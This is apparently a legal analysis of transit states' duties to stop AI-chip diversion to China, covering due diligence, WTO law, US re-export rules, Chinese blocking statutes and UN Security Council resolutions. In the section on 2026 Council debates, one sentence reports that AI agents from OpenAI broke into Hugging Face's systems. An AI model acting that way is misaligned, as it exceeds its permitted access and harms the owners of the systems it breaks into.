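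The ICJ case closest to a dispute over a smuggling route, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), was more favourable to the transit state. The United States complained that Nicaragua let weapons cross its territory to rebels in El Salvador. The Court thought it unreasonable to expect more diligence from Nicaragua than El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had together achieved against the same traffic. Malaysia could make the same argument about servers, because American suppliers and agents have better information about the buyers and have still repeatedly failed to stop shipments at the start of the journey.

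### Why evading a US licence rule does not injure the United States in law

The argument for a duty fails mainly on the third element, a right of another state. A US licence requirement is American domestic law, and no general rule entitles the United States to have other governments enforce it. Evading the licence may damage American policy, but the ICJ held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), a dispute about foreign shareholders, that a state is responsible only if it infringes a right, not if it merely harms an interest.

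A Chinese company that trains a commercial model on smuggled H100s infringes no American right. Even a Chinese military laboratory would probably infringe none merely by training a model, because general international law does not limit armaments. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that only rules a state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, can limit its level of arms. American reasons for wanting China's military to lack these chips, however good, do not create a duty on China to go without them or on Malaysia to keep them away.

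The United States has a sovereign right to decide what leaves its territory, but that right concerns what it does at its own border. At best, an American lawyer could argue that a buyer who lies about the destination defeats the right, which would carry some weight if the Malaysian government had organised the lie. But extending the right to everything that later happens to the goods abroad would oblige every country to enforce all the others' export laws, and Malaysia would have to enforce Chinese export controls as well.

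Serious harm would be difficult to prove for most shipments. One server adds little to China's computing power, and it contributes to an injury only if someone trains a model, builds something with it and uses that against another state. CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change* lists among the Court's conclusions that an injured state can obtain reparation only if it shows a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. The Court left causation and the apportionment of responsibility to be assessed case by case. That assessment would be unusually hard for chips because several transit countries and many dealers are involved.

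The result changes if the transit state knows that someone is preparing a serious attack. For example, another government might give Malaysia network logs showing that a tenant in Johor is using its cluster to break into hospital systems and is about to disable them. The attack would violate the target state's sovereignty and could kill people. Malaysia would know of it and could disconnect the tenant. All four elements would be present, whether or not the chips had a valid US licence.

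A shipment to a laboratory known to be planning a particular attack makes a weaker case, because the harmful act would take place in another country, whereas *Corfu Channel* concerned acts on the state's own territory. The ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide has no territorial limit on its face, but it based this on the Genocide Convention. So the general duty fits rented computing power better than smuggled hardware, although Malaysia's permit rule covers only the hardware. The duty would require the government to deal with one dangerous user, but not to set up a licensing system.

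### Whether the duty applies to computer networks

Even the hospital example assumes that due diligence applies to cyber operations, which some governments dispute. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out the case in favour. It is not binding, and was written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or computer infrastructure under its control, for cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. Most of the group rejected a further duty to monitor networks in advance.

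The *Manual* also covers states that data merely cross. The first edition, in 2013, left open whether they have a duty to act. By 2017 the experts thought that such a state must act if it knows of the operation and can effectively stop it. It rarely can, because blocked data usually take another route. A country that hosts a rented cluster can stop the computation by disconnecting the customer, as when chips in Johor process data from China. Malaysia may therefore be a transit state for chips, but in the *Manual*'s terms it would be the territory from which the operation runs.

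In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Malaysia and the United States, agreed on a voluntary, non-binding norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. Its successor explained in 2021 that a state notified of such an act, including one passing through its territory, should take reasonable and feasible steps against it, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

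France, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands regard cyber due diligence as a legal obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubt that there is enough state practice to establish one. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. An American claim against a transit state such as Malaysia would therefore have to rely on a duty whose existence Washington has declined to accept, and Malaysia would cite the 2021 statement in reply.

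### Helping another state to break the law

A separate rule makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set it out in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the ICJ accepted it as customary law in the Bosnia case. The rule applies only if the assisting state knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be unlawful if that state committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the state must also intend its help to facilitate the act.

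Ordinary diversion does not meet these conditions. China breaks no international obligation by receiving chips that the United States would prefer to withhold, so there is no wrongful act to assist. The seller is normally a private company whose conduct does not count as the state's, and failing to stop it is not assistance. In the Bosnia case, the ICJ associated complicity with positive action, while a state can breach a duty of prevention by doing nothing. Article 16 would matter if a transit government itself, perhaps through an agency acting on its instructions, supplied computing power to a state that it knew was using that power for an unlawful attack.

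### What trade law lets a willing transit state do

A government with no duty to stop diversion may still want to do so, and it must then consider its obligations to the countries whose trade it interrupts. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, guarantees freedom of transit. Goods are in transit when their passage through a country is only part of a journey that begins and ends elsewhere, even if they change ships or are stored in a warehouse there. The transit country may not discriminate by origin or destination, and its regulations must be reasonable. Servers shipped from Taiwan to Hong Kong that change planes in Kuala Lumpur fall under this article.

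In the more common diversion route, a Malaysian company imports servers, takes delivery and later sells them to China. The second journey is an export from Malaysia, so it falls under GATT Article XI, which generally prohibits export restrictions other than duties and charges. Malaysia's permit requirement covers export, re-export, transshipment and transit, so it has to satisfy both Article XI and Article V, which protects freedom of transit. Limiting the requirement to American chips also creates a needless problem because it distinguishes goods by origin. A threshold based on technical performance would be easier to defend.

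The law of the sea gives transit countries even less power to act against ships that do not call at their ports. States bordering an international strait may not hamper transit passage, so Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia cannot halt a ship in the Strait of Malacca simply because it carries servers to China.

An exception in Article XX(d) of the GATT permits measures necessary to enforce a country's own valid laws, such as those against false customs declarations. In *Mexico – Taxes on Soft Drinks* (2006), the WTO's Appellate Body read "laws or regulations" in that provision as covering only the domestic law of the country invoking it. A transit state therefore could not use the exception to enforce American law directly and would need a rule of its own.

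Article XXI, the security exception, is more promising. It allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include war or "other emergency in international relations", and trade in goods carried on directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment. A separate clause covers action that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution could justify action under that clause, but an American request could not.

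For decades states disagreed about whether anyone could review the use of this exception. A WTO panel decided the point in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case that happened to concern Article V as well. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that a state is the sole judge of its own security. The panel disagreed in part and applied a test with several steps:

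1. The panel itself decides whether an emergency existed when the state acted. Armed conflict qualifies, as does a grave crisis or general instability in or around the state. Ordinary political or economic disagreement does not.
2. The state identifies its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
3. The measure must have a plausible connection with protecting those interests in that emergency.

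Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. Malaysia could not make that argument about its relations with China. The United States lost a similar case in December 2022, when another panel found that tension over Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify American rules on labelling goods from there. The United States appealed and maintains that security measures are not open to review.

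For a transit state, the clause on military supply is the better option. It could support a catch-all control aimed at military users, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on all advanced chips for all Chinese companies, most of which have no military connection. It is unsettled how far the clause's word "indirectly" covers goods with both civilian and military uses. China would have to bring a complaint before the WTO could rule, and the losing state could then delay the outcome indefinitely by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. China and Singapore have joined an interim appeal arrangement that prevents this delay in disputes between them.

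Rented computing power falls under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each member has to open a sector only if it lists that sector in its own schedule, and WTO members have not settled whether cloud computing belongs with computer services or with telecommunications. These commitments protect foreign services and suppliers but do not generally give foreign customers a right to buy. So Malaysia would probably not break its commitments by stopping a Malaysian data-centre company from renting chips to a customer in Shanghai. A Chinese-owned data centre in Johor would have a stronger complaint, because it is a foreign supplier established in Malaysia, and a rule that singled it out could breach the duty to treat suppliers from different members equally. The GATS has its own security exception, which includes services supplied directly or indirectly to provision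 a military establishment.

Trade law leaves a transit state fairly free to require permits, check end users and refuse military customers, as long as it acts under its own law and treats destinations alike where it can. A blanket ban on sales to one country carries much more legal risk.

### Whether US re-export rules exceed American jurisdiction

The American rules raise a different difficulty because they govern what companies do in other countries. The remote access rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips involving Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It also covers data centres abroad that provide significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5), which include China and Russia. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts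 Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will serve such customers, and that existing data centres have 90 days to obtain approval.

International lawyers generally look for a connection between a state and the conduct it regulates. Usually the conduct occurs on the state's territory, involves its nationals, or seriously affects it or threatens its security. When a Malaysian company sells a Taiwan-made server to a Chinese buyer, the sale has neither of the first two connections to the United States. The US export rule relies on the American technology in the server.

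European governments attacked that reasoning in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no authority over whoever held them abroad. A Dutch court then ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company in the Netherlands, to fulfil its contract despite the US ban. The court rejected the nationality, security and effects arguments. The United States lifted the measures that November but kept the legal theory and has since expanded it.

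Defenders of the rules answer that the United States is only setting conditions on its own technology, which foreign companies can choose not to use. They add that a state may protect itself against threats from abroad, and that American officials enforce the rules within the United States, by prosecuting people who come within their reach or cutting off supplies. They can cite the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the ICJ's predecessor barred a state from exercising its power in another state's territory but left it considerable freedom to apply its laws to conduct abroad.

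The reply is strongest where the sanction is a refusal to supply. The ICJ held in the *Nicaragua* case that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it, so the United States can stop chip sales to Malaysian companies without first proving that Malaysia broke the law. Prosecuting a Malaysian for a sale between Malaysia and China is harder to justify. The security argument is plausible if the buyer designs missiles, but much less plausible if the buyer is an online retailer. The November rule partly addresses this weakness by exempting certain recommendation systems used by online retailers and social media platforms.

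Even if the American position were entirely correct, it would still create no duty for the Malaysian government.

### China's blocking and countermeasure laws

China rejects the American claim. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports. Neither statement named a specific measure. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's account of the meeting did not mention chip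 controls.

Since 2020 Beijing has built up several overlapping legal instruments that allow it to act, which Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes. The following four matter most to a data centre, carrier or reseller in a transit country.

| Instrument | Issued | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Rules | January 2021 | The commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from trading normally with third countries |
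| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | The government can sanction foreign parties, and Chinese parties can sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them |
| Decree 834, on supply chains | March 2026 | Officials can investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, and restrict their trade and investment |
| Decree 835, on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | April 2026 | The justice ministry can designate a foreign measure as improper and forbid anyone to carry it out |

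Decree 835 is the broadest of them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, officials must consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. After a designation, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help others do so. Foreign companies that promote or implement it risk asset freezes, fines and bans on trade with China or on receiving Chinese data. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption.

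A US rule that prevents a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia may still fall first under China's older Blocking Rules. Article 19 of the decree gives priority to existing provisions on foreign bans that affect trade between Chinese parties and third countries. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* identifies the Blocking Rules as an instrument aimed at that situation. China did not use them for five years. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry issued what appears to be the first formal order under them, against US sanctions connected with Iranian oil (Conventus Law, 2026).

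A Shanghai maritime court has already applied China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to a company from a transit state. Casares-Lauritsen describes the case in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*. A Singapore carrier accepted cargo from the Hong Kong affiliate of a Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. After loading, the carrier asked who the end users were, learned that the goods were bound for Venezuela and Nicaragua, and returned them. The court held that Chinese law overrode the contract's choice of Singapore law and that compliance with a foreign restriction was no defence. It ordered the carrier to pay about 4.99 million yuan plus interest.

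It was a first-instance ruling, and the court also relied on a second ground, that the relevant contract terms were unenforceable. But China's Supreme People's Court has published the case as a model for lower courts. On Casares-Lauritsen's reading, the carrier's weak point was that American law had probably not required it to return the cargo. The Entity List restricts controlled items, but it does not make it unlawful to carry everything that a listed company's affiliates ship. A reseller that refuses to send an H100 to Shanghai can at least point to an actual licence requirement, though it is uncertain whether that would satisfy a Chinese court. Two American banks that had to block payments under US sanctions are now being sued in Beijing and Shanghai, and the rulings should help clarify this.

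China's objection is less convincing in principle because China makes similar claims itself. Decree 835 asserts Chinese jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced controls on certain foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% by value of Chinese rare earths, which Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) compares to the American foreign direct product rule. China later suspended these controls until 10 November 2026. The United States has penalised Americans since 1977 for complying with certain foreign boycotts, so it too has long told companies to disregard other countries' trade restrictions.

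Companies in transit states face penalties from both the United States and China. After Washington warned against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world, China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who implemented the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers and American suppliers could hardly satisfy both governments.

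Malaysia can relieve some of that pressure on its companies by passing its own law. A company that turns away a customer to comply with a Malaysian statute is obeying the law of the place where it operates, and a permit requirement for goods leaving Port Klang is not extraterritorial. This protection is incomplete because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also covers discriminatory measures that are not extraterritorial, and Beijing could treat a Malaysian statute as the American rule under another name. Decree 835 would then allow it to retaliate against Malaysia itself in trade, investment or aid. Beijing would have less reason to retaliate if the permit requirement applied to every destination.

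## What the UN Security Council has required and could require

If the UN Security Council ordered every state to stop certain shipments of AI chips, Malaysia could hold a crate of servers without appearing to enforce American law. The United States would not have to prove that the shipment infringed one of its rights, which is the step where the due diligence argument fails. The Council imposed duties on all countries concerning terrorism in 2001 and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004. The 2004 resolution requires controls on transit, transshipment and re-export. Neither resolution mentions AI, so whether they apply to it depends largely on how broadly their wording is read.

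### How a Council decision binds every state

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on substance needs nine votes. Any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

The Security Council's power to bind states comes from the UN Charter, mainly Chapter VII. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that something threatens the peace, Article 41 lets it require measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade. UN members agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so even a state that had no seat on the Council and opposed the measure must comply. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over obligations under other treaties, including the GATT.

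Only some paragraphs of a Security Council resolution are binding. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that states must act where the Council "decides" something, but that "calls upon" and "encourages" introduce recommendations. Even a binding paragraph obliges governments and not companies, so a Malaysian reseller is not bound until Malaysia puts the duty into its own law.

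### Terrorist finance, weapons and the use of territory

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001 (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). Its binding paragraphs require states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts, and forbid anyone in their territory to make funds, economic resources or "financial or other related services" available to such people. States must also eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, deny them safe haven, and prevent them from using the state's territory against other countries. A later paragraph covers traffic in "sensitive materials" and terrorists' use of communications technology, which seem closer to AI, but it only calls upon states to exchange information.

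The duty on economic resources is more useful here than the duty to cut off weapons, because an Nvidia server is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. Computing time has a market price, so a data centre that provides it to a terrorist group gives that group something of value. Resolution 2368 (United Nations, 2017) supports this reading. It confirms that the asset freeze on the Islamic State (ISIL), Al-Qaida and their listed associates covers resources of every kind, including those used for "Internet hosting and related services". Renting out chips is arguably a related service. If so, a data centre in Johor is barred from renting chips to a listed group, and Malaysia must have a law that prevents it.

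The duty on territory in Resolution 1373 also covers terrorists who are not on the list. If a group used the Johor cluster to plan an attack on a foreign power grid, Malaysia would have to prevent that use. Governments that doubt whether due diligence applies to cyber operations cannot rely on that doubt to avoid this duty, because it comes from a Council decision. It is less clear how hard Malaysia must look for such use. The text has no knowledge requirement, but a court would probably treat the duty as one of conduct, like the duty to prevent genocide.

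Even on a generous reading, Resolution 1373 does not cover most diversion. It does not define terrorism, but no plausible definition would cover a dealer reselling H100s in Shenzhen or a Chinese company training a chatbot in Johor.

The Council has a committee to monitor Resolution 1373, and on 29 December 2025 it unanimously extended the mandate of the committee's expert staff to January 2029, according to the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025). The United States wrote the draft, which left the staff's tasks unchanged, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The committee can advise states on new technology, but it works slowly and its advice is not binding. It issued principles on drones in December 2023 and on financial technology in January 2025, but had not yet begun the principles it had promised on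 information and communication technology, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Council members know of the problem, since speakers at a 2026 meeting on ISIL listed advanced AI among the tools that the group and its affiliates increasingly use, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*.

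### The Khan network and the drafting of Resolution 1540

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found parts for centrifuges used to enrich uranium. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and traders had sent them through Dubai towards Libya. The manufacturer said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. A.Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, was behind the order. His private network also sold enrichment technology to Iran and North Korea.

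Existing law could do little against such a network. The main treaties aimed to stop governments from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and, apart from the chemical weapons treaty, hardly dealt with private traders. The voluntary groups in which supplier countries coordinate their export controls could adapt faster, but neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to them.

President George W. Bush had asked the Council for a resolution that September, before the seizure, when the main fear was that terrorists might obtain such weapons. Khan's network showed that private actors could also supply them. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says the resolution's coverage is broad because private actors can both seek and supply these weapons. The permanent members negotiated the text largely among themselves, and the Council adopted it unanimously on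 28 April 2004. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasted that speed with the slower pace usual for treaties.

The United States wanted Resolution 1540 to authorise states to intercept and seize weapons in transit, but other Council members, notably China, rejected the clause. In December 2002, Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and had to let it go because nobody had a legal ground to keep the cargo. Paragraph 10 only calls upon states to cooperate against trafficking in ways that international law already allows, so the resolution gives no country a right to stop a ship in the Strait of Malacca, for example.

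The binding duties are in the first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004). States must not support non-State actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons, and from assisting or financing anyone who tries. They must also maintain domestic controls against proliferation, including over "related materials".

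Under paragraph 3(d), those controls must include laws "to control export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export", end-user controls, controls on related financing and transport, and penalties. A government that licenses exports but ignores containers transferred between ships in its port has therefore not done enough. No other Council text comes closer to a general duty on transit states, but the paragraph covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. The controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but Ahlström observes that the resolution gives no criteria for judging either and sets no sanction for states that fall short.

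### Chips and model weights as related materials

An item is a related material if it is either covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list, and if it could be used to design, develop, produce or use one of the three kinds of weapon or their means of delivery.

Advanced chips easily meet the condition on use, since nuclear laboratories simulate explosions on supercomputers. Model weights could meet it too, because the definition includes technology as well as equipment, and a capable model might help someone design a pathogen. But laptops and steel also meet it, so in practice whether an item is covered depends mostly on the lists.

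The H100 is on the American control list but, as Ahlström points out, the resolution does not specify whose list counts. If any country's list were enough, the United States could oblige 192 other governments to control a chip by listing it, and China could do the same with rare earths. It is hard to believe that the Council intended this. Paragraph 6 calls upon states to develop control lists "when necessary", which would make little sense if another country's list already bound them. The better reading is that Malaysia's own list determines what Malaysia must control, apart from items covered by treaties and supplier arrangements.

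A transit state can largely decide whether the duty covers chips. If Malaysia puts the H100 on its control list, paragraph 3(d) requires it to have effective transit and re-export controls on that chip, and failing to enforce them would breach international law as well as domestic policy. Malaysia could also remove the chip from the list.

Even with a better definition, paragraph 3(d) would require a state only to control exports, not to refuse them. If Malaysia made dealers apply for permits, checked the end user and then approved a sale to a commercial laboratory in Shanghai, it could comply fully with Resolution 1540 while defeating the purpose of the American controls. The paragraph is even less applicable to rented computing power, because it covers only services connected with an export or transshipment, such as financing and transport, and renting out a cluster is neither an export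 nor a transshipment.

### A shipment with a known weapons use

Suppose a dealer in Kuala Lumpur learns that the buyer of eight H100s is designing a pathogen for an extremist group. Paragraph 2 would apply even if no control list mentioned the chips. Malaysia must have and enforce a law against assisting the group's attempt. Because the dealer's assistance could be servers, copied model weights or an account on a rented cluster, paragraph 2 covers computing power better than the export-control paragraph does.

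The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* makes clear that the group does not have to be a terrorist one. Paragraph 2 of the resolution applies equally to a criminal who wants to sell the pathogen. A catch-all control would let customs hold the goods while police investigate.

The case under Resolution 1540 is narrow because it requires a weapons purpose and someone who knows about it. The resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it excludes cyberattacks, however destructive. A country's duty to stop a tenant from using rented computing power to disable hospitals would come from due diligence, or from Resolution 1373 if the attack was terrorist.

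### Companies that act for their government

Paragraphs 1 and 2 concern non-State actors, which the resolution defines as people or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity at issue. A Chinese company that trains a model for the People's Liberation Army under a government contract acts under such authority, so neither paragraph covers it, even if the model helps to design missiles for nuclear warheads. A Chinese company that trains a commercial chatbot is a non-State actor, but the paragraphs do not cover it either, because it is not trying to build a weapon. American officials worry mainly about these two kinds of buyer.

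The definition also allows a government to shield a company by saying it authorised the work. Pakistan instead treated Khan's sales as private dealings, which placed them within the definition.

Paragraph 3 is broader. Ahlström reads it as a set of general obligations because it does not mention non-State actors. The United States could therefore argue that Malaysia must keep listed chips out of a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, and paragraph 5 of the resolution preserves rights and obligations under that treaty. The argument would be stronger for a secret biological or chemical weapons programme, because separate treaties ban those weapons for all their parties, including China. The United States would then have to show that the chips were going to such a programme and not merely to a military customer.

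### Cargo inspection for North Korea and Iran

The Council can deal with a government directly by naming the state, as it did with North Korea and Iran. It tightened the cargo rules in stages.

| Resolution | Target | Duty concerning cargo |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | North Korea | The Council called upon states to cooperate against trafficking, including by inspecting cargo as necessary |
| 1874 (2009) | North Korea | It called upon states to inspect cargo in their territory on reasonable suspicion, and required them to seize banned items they found |
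| 1929 (2010) | Iran | It made the same request and imposed the same duty to seize |
| 2094 (2013) | North Korea | It required states to inspect cargo when they had credible information that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| 2270 (2016) | North Korea | It required states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea, including cargo in transit and in free trade zones |

Resolution 2270 removed the need for suspicion before an inspection, so a port authority in Malaysia must inspect a container bound for North Korea even if nobody has reported anything unusual. In December 2017, Resolution 2397 added a ban on supplying North Korea with any goods in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and integrated circuits. Every UN member therefore already has a binding duty to keep Nvidia servers from reaching North Korea through its territory, with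 or without an American licence and whether the buyer is a ministry or a trader.

These resolutions are easier to apply than a rule based on processing performance, because a customs officer needs only the destination and a customs code, although smugglers can lie about both. The rules are less clear for rented computing power. The asset freeze bars states from making economic resources available to listed people and companies, and to North Korean government entities that those states determine are associated with its nuclear or missile programmes. The freeze would probably cover a cluster rented in Johor if the tenant's identity were known.

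The sanctions on Iran were narrower. They banned listed nuclear and missile items, and other goods that a state itself determined would contribute to specified nuclear activities or delivery systems. A transit government that made no such determination about AI chips could let most of them through.

States' duties under the UN sanctions on North Korea remain in force, but the panel of experts that monitored them closed at the end of April 2024. The panel had reported on violations for almost 15 years under a mandate that needed regular renewal. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed another extension, while China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. At the time, the panel was examining reports that Russia had obtained North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries created their own monitoring team, which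 has no UN mandate and no member from Southeast Asia.

The Council's members disagree about whether its sanctions on Iran are in force. The Council ended them in 2015 as part of the nuclear agreement, but included a procedure known as snapback. If a party to the agreement reported serious non-performance, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 28 August 2025. A draft to continue the suspension received only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return by six months failed a week later. Most Western governments hold that the sanctions returned on 27 September, but China, Russia and Iran say the European notification was invalid. Permanent members therefore disagree about whether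 the Charter requires a transit country such as Malaysia to enforce the sanctions at its ports.

Duties in a Security Council resolution on AI chips would normally last until the Council repealed them, so a single veto could keep them in place. But expert bodies usually have fixed mandates, so a single veto could end the monitoring by blocking its renewal. The committee that monitors Resolution 1540 has a mandate until 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024). A monitor for AI chips would be safer with no expiry date, but a state that expected to be monitored would be unlikely to agree to that.

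### Whether the Council may legislate

Before 2001 the Council had mostly used Chapter VII in particular crises, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 instead set permanent rules for all states. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, objected in 2004 that the Council should not legislate for the world, especially when its permanent members kept nuclear weapons. India complained that the Council was taking on ever wider powers. Algeria argued that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to make general law, and Indonesia maintained that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily.

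At an open meeting on 22 April 2004, most of the delegations that spoke supported the draft's aims, but most also had reservations about the procedure, according to Ahlström. Some disliked having to pass laws that their parliaments had not debated. According to the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012), the drafters added a paragraph to ease such concerns, recognising that some states would need assistance. Resolution 1373 had no such paragraph.

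The legal reply relies on the Charter's wording. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require a particular crisis, although the Council had habitually acted in response to one. Article 41's list of permitted measures is not exhaustive. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected a defendant's argument that the Council had no power to create the court, holding that Article 41 was broad enough to allow it. Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes Resolution 1540 manifestly unlawful, and suggests that compliance is the best practical sign of whether states accept it. Pakistan voted for the resolution despite its objections, and most states have since reported measures under it. In 2014 the Council again imposed general duties, this time on foreign terrorist fighters, and in 2017 it required every state to develop systems for collecting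 airline passenger records.

These replies are stronger for measures against terrorism than for limits on another country's military computing. Ahlström notes that the Charter gives the Council only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments, which fits the *Nicaragua* rule that limits on a state's armaments need its consent. A resolution to keep chips from China's army would affect a state's level of armament, unlike one to keep them from a terrorist laboratory, so the Council would have to present it as a response to a specific threat.

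Resolution 1540 also extended rules that states had largely accepted, since by 2004 almost every country had joined at least one treaty restricting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No treaty restricts the possession of powerful chips or AI models. The Council later became more cautious even on nuclear matters. Resolution 1887 of 2009, which the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) reproduces alongside the earlier text, only calls upon states to adopt stricter export controls for nuclear fuel technology.

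### Council debates on AI in 2025 and 2026

The Council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023 and did so again in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate on 24 September 2025. Members worried about military misuse and unequal access, and disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised control by international bodies.

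France convened another Council meeting on 23 September 2026, two months after AI agents from the American developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The French foreign minister wanted an international framework for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

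Kratsios again opposed a "global regulatory scheme" and wanted the Council to focus on sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement. The proposals that attracted attention concerned testing, incident reporting and biological weapons, and none would have given transit states any duty concerning chips.

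At the first meeting, in 2023, China's ambassador criticised developed countries that sought technological dominance and put up barriers against others. In 2021 China had sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging states not to maintain restrictions on peaceful technology that conflicted with their treaty obligations. The Assembly adopted it over American opposition. China would probably raise the same complaint in any Council negotiation on chips.

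### A duty that all five permanent members might accept

Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that Resolution 1540 doesn't cover AI-enabled weapons, and proposes amending it or adopting a new resolution. A new resolution would be simpler, since reopening Resolution 1540 would let any permanent member try to weaken the existing duties. It would have the best chance of adoption if it only required States to keep the weights of certain frontier models from non-State actors who want nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

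Such a resolution could require every state to:

- criminalise the transfer of those weights to such people, and of access to the models for a weapons purpose;
- make companies that hold the weights secure them against theft;
- control the weights in transit and re-export, including transfers over a network;
- require data centres to refuse a customer once they know of a weapons purpose.

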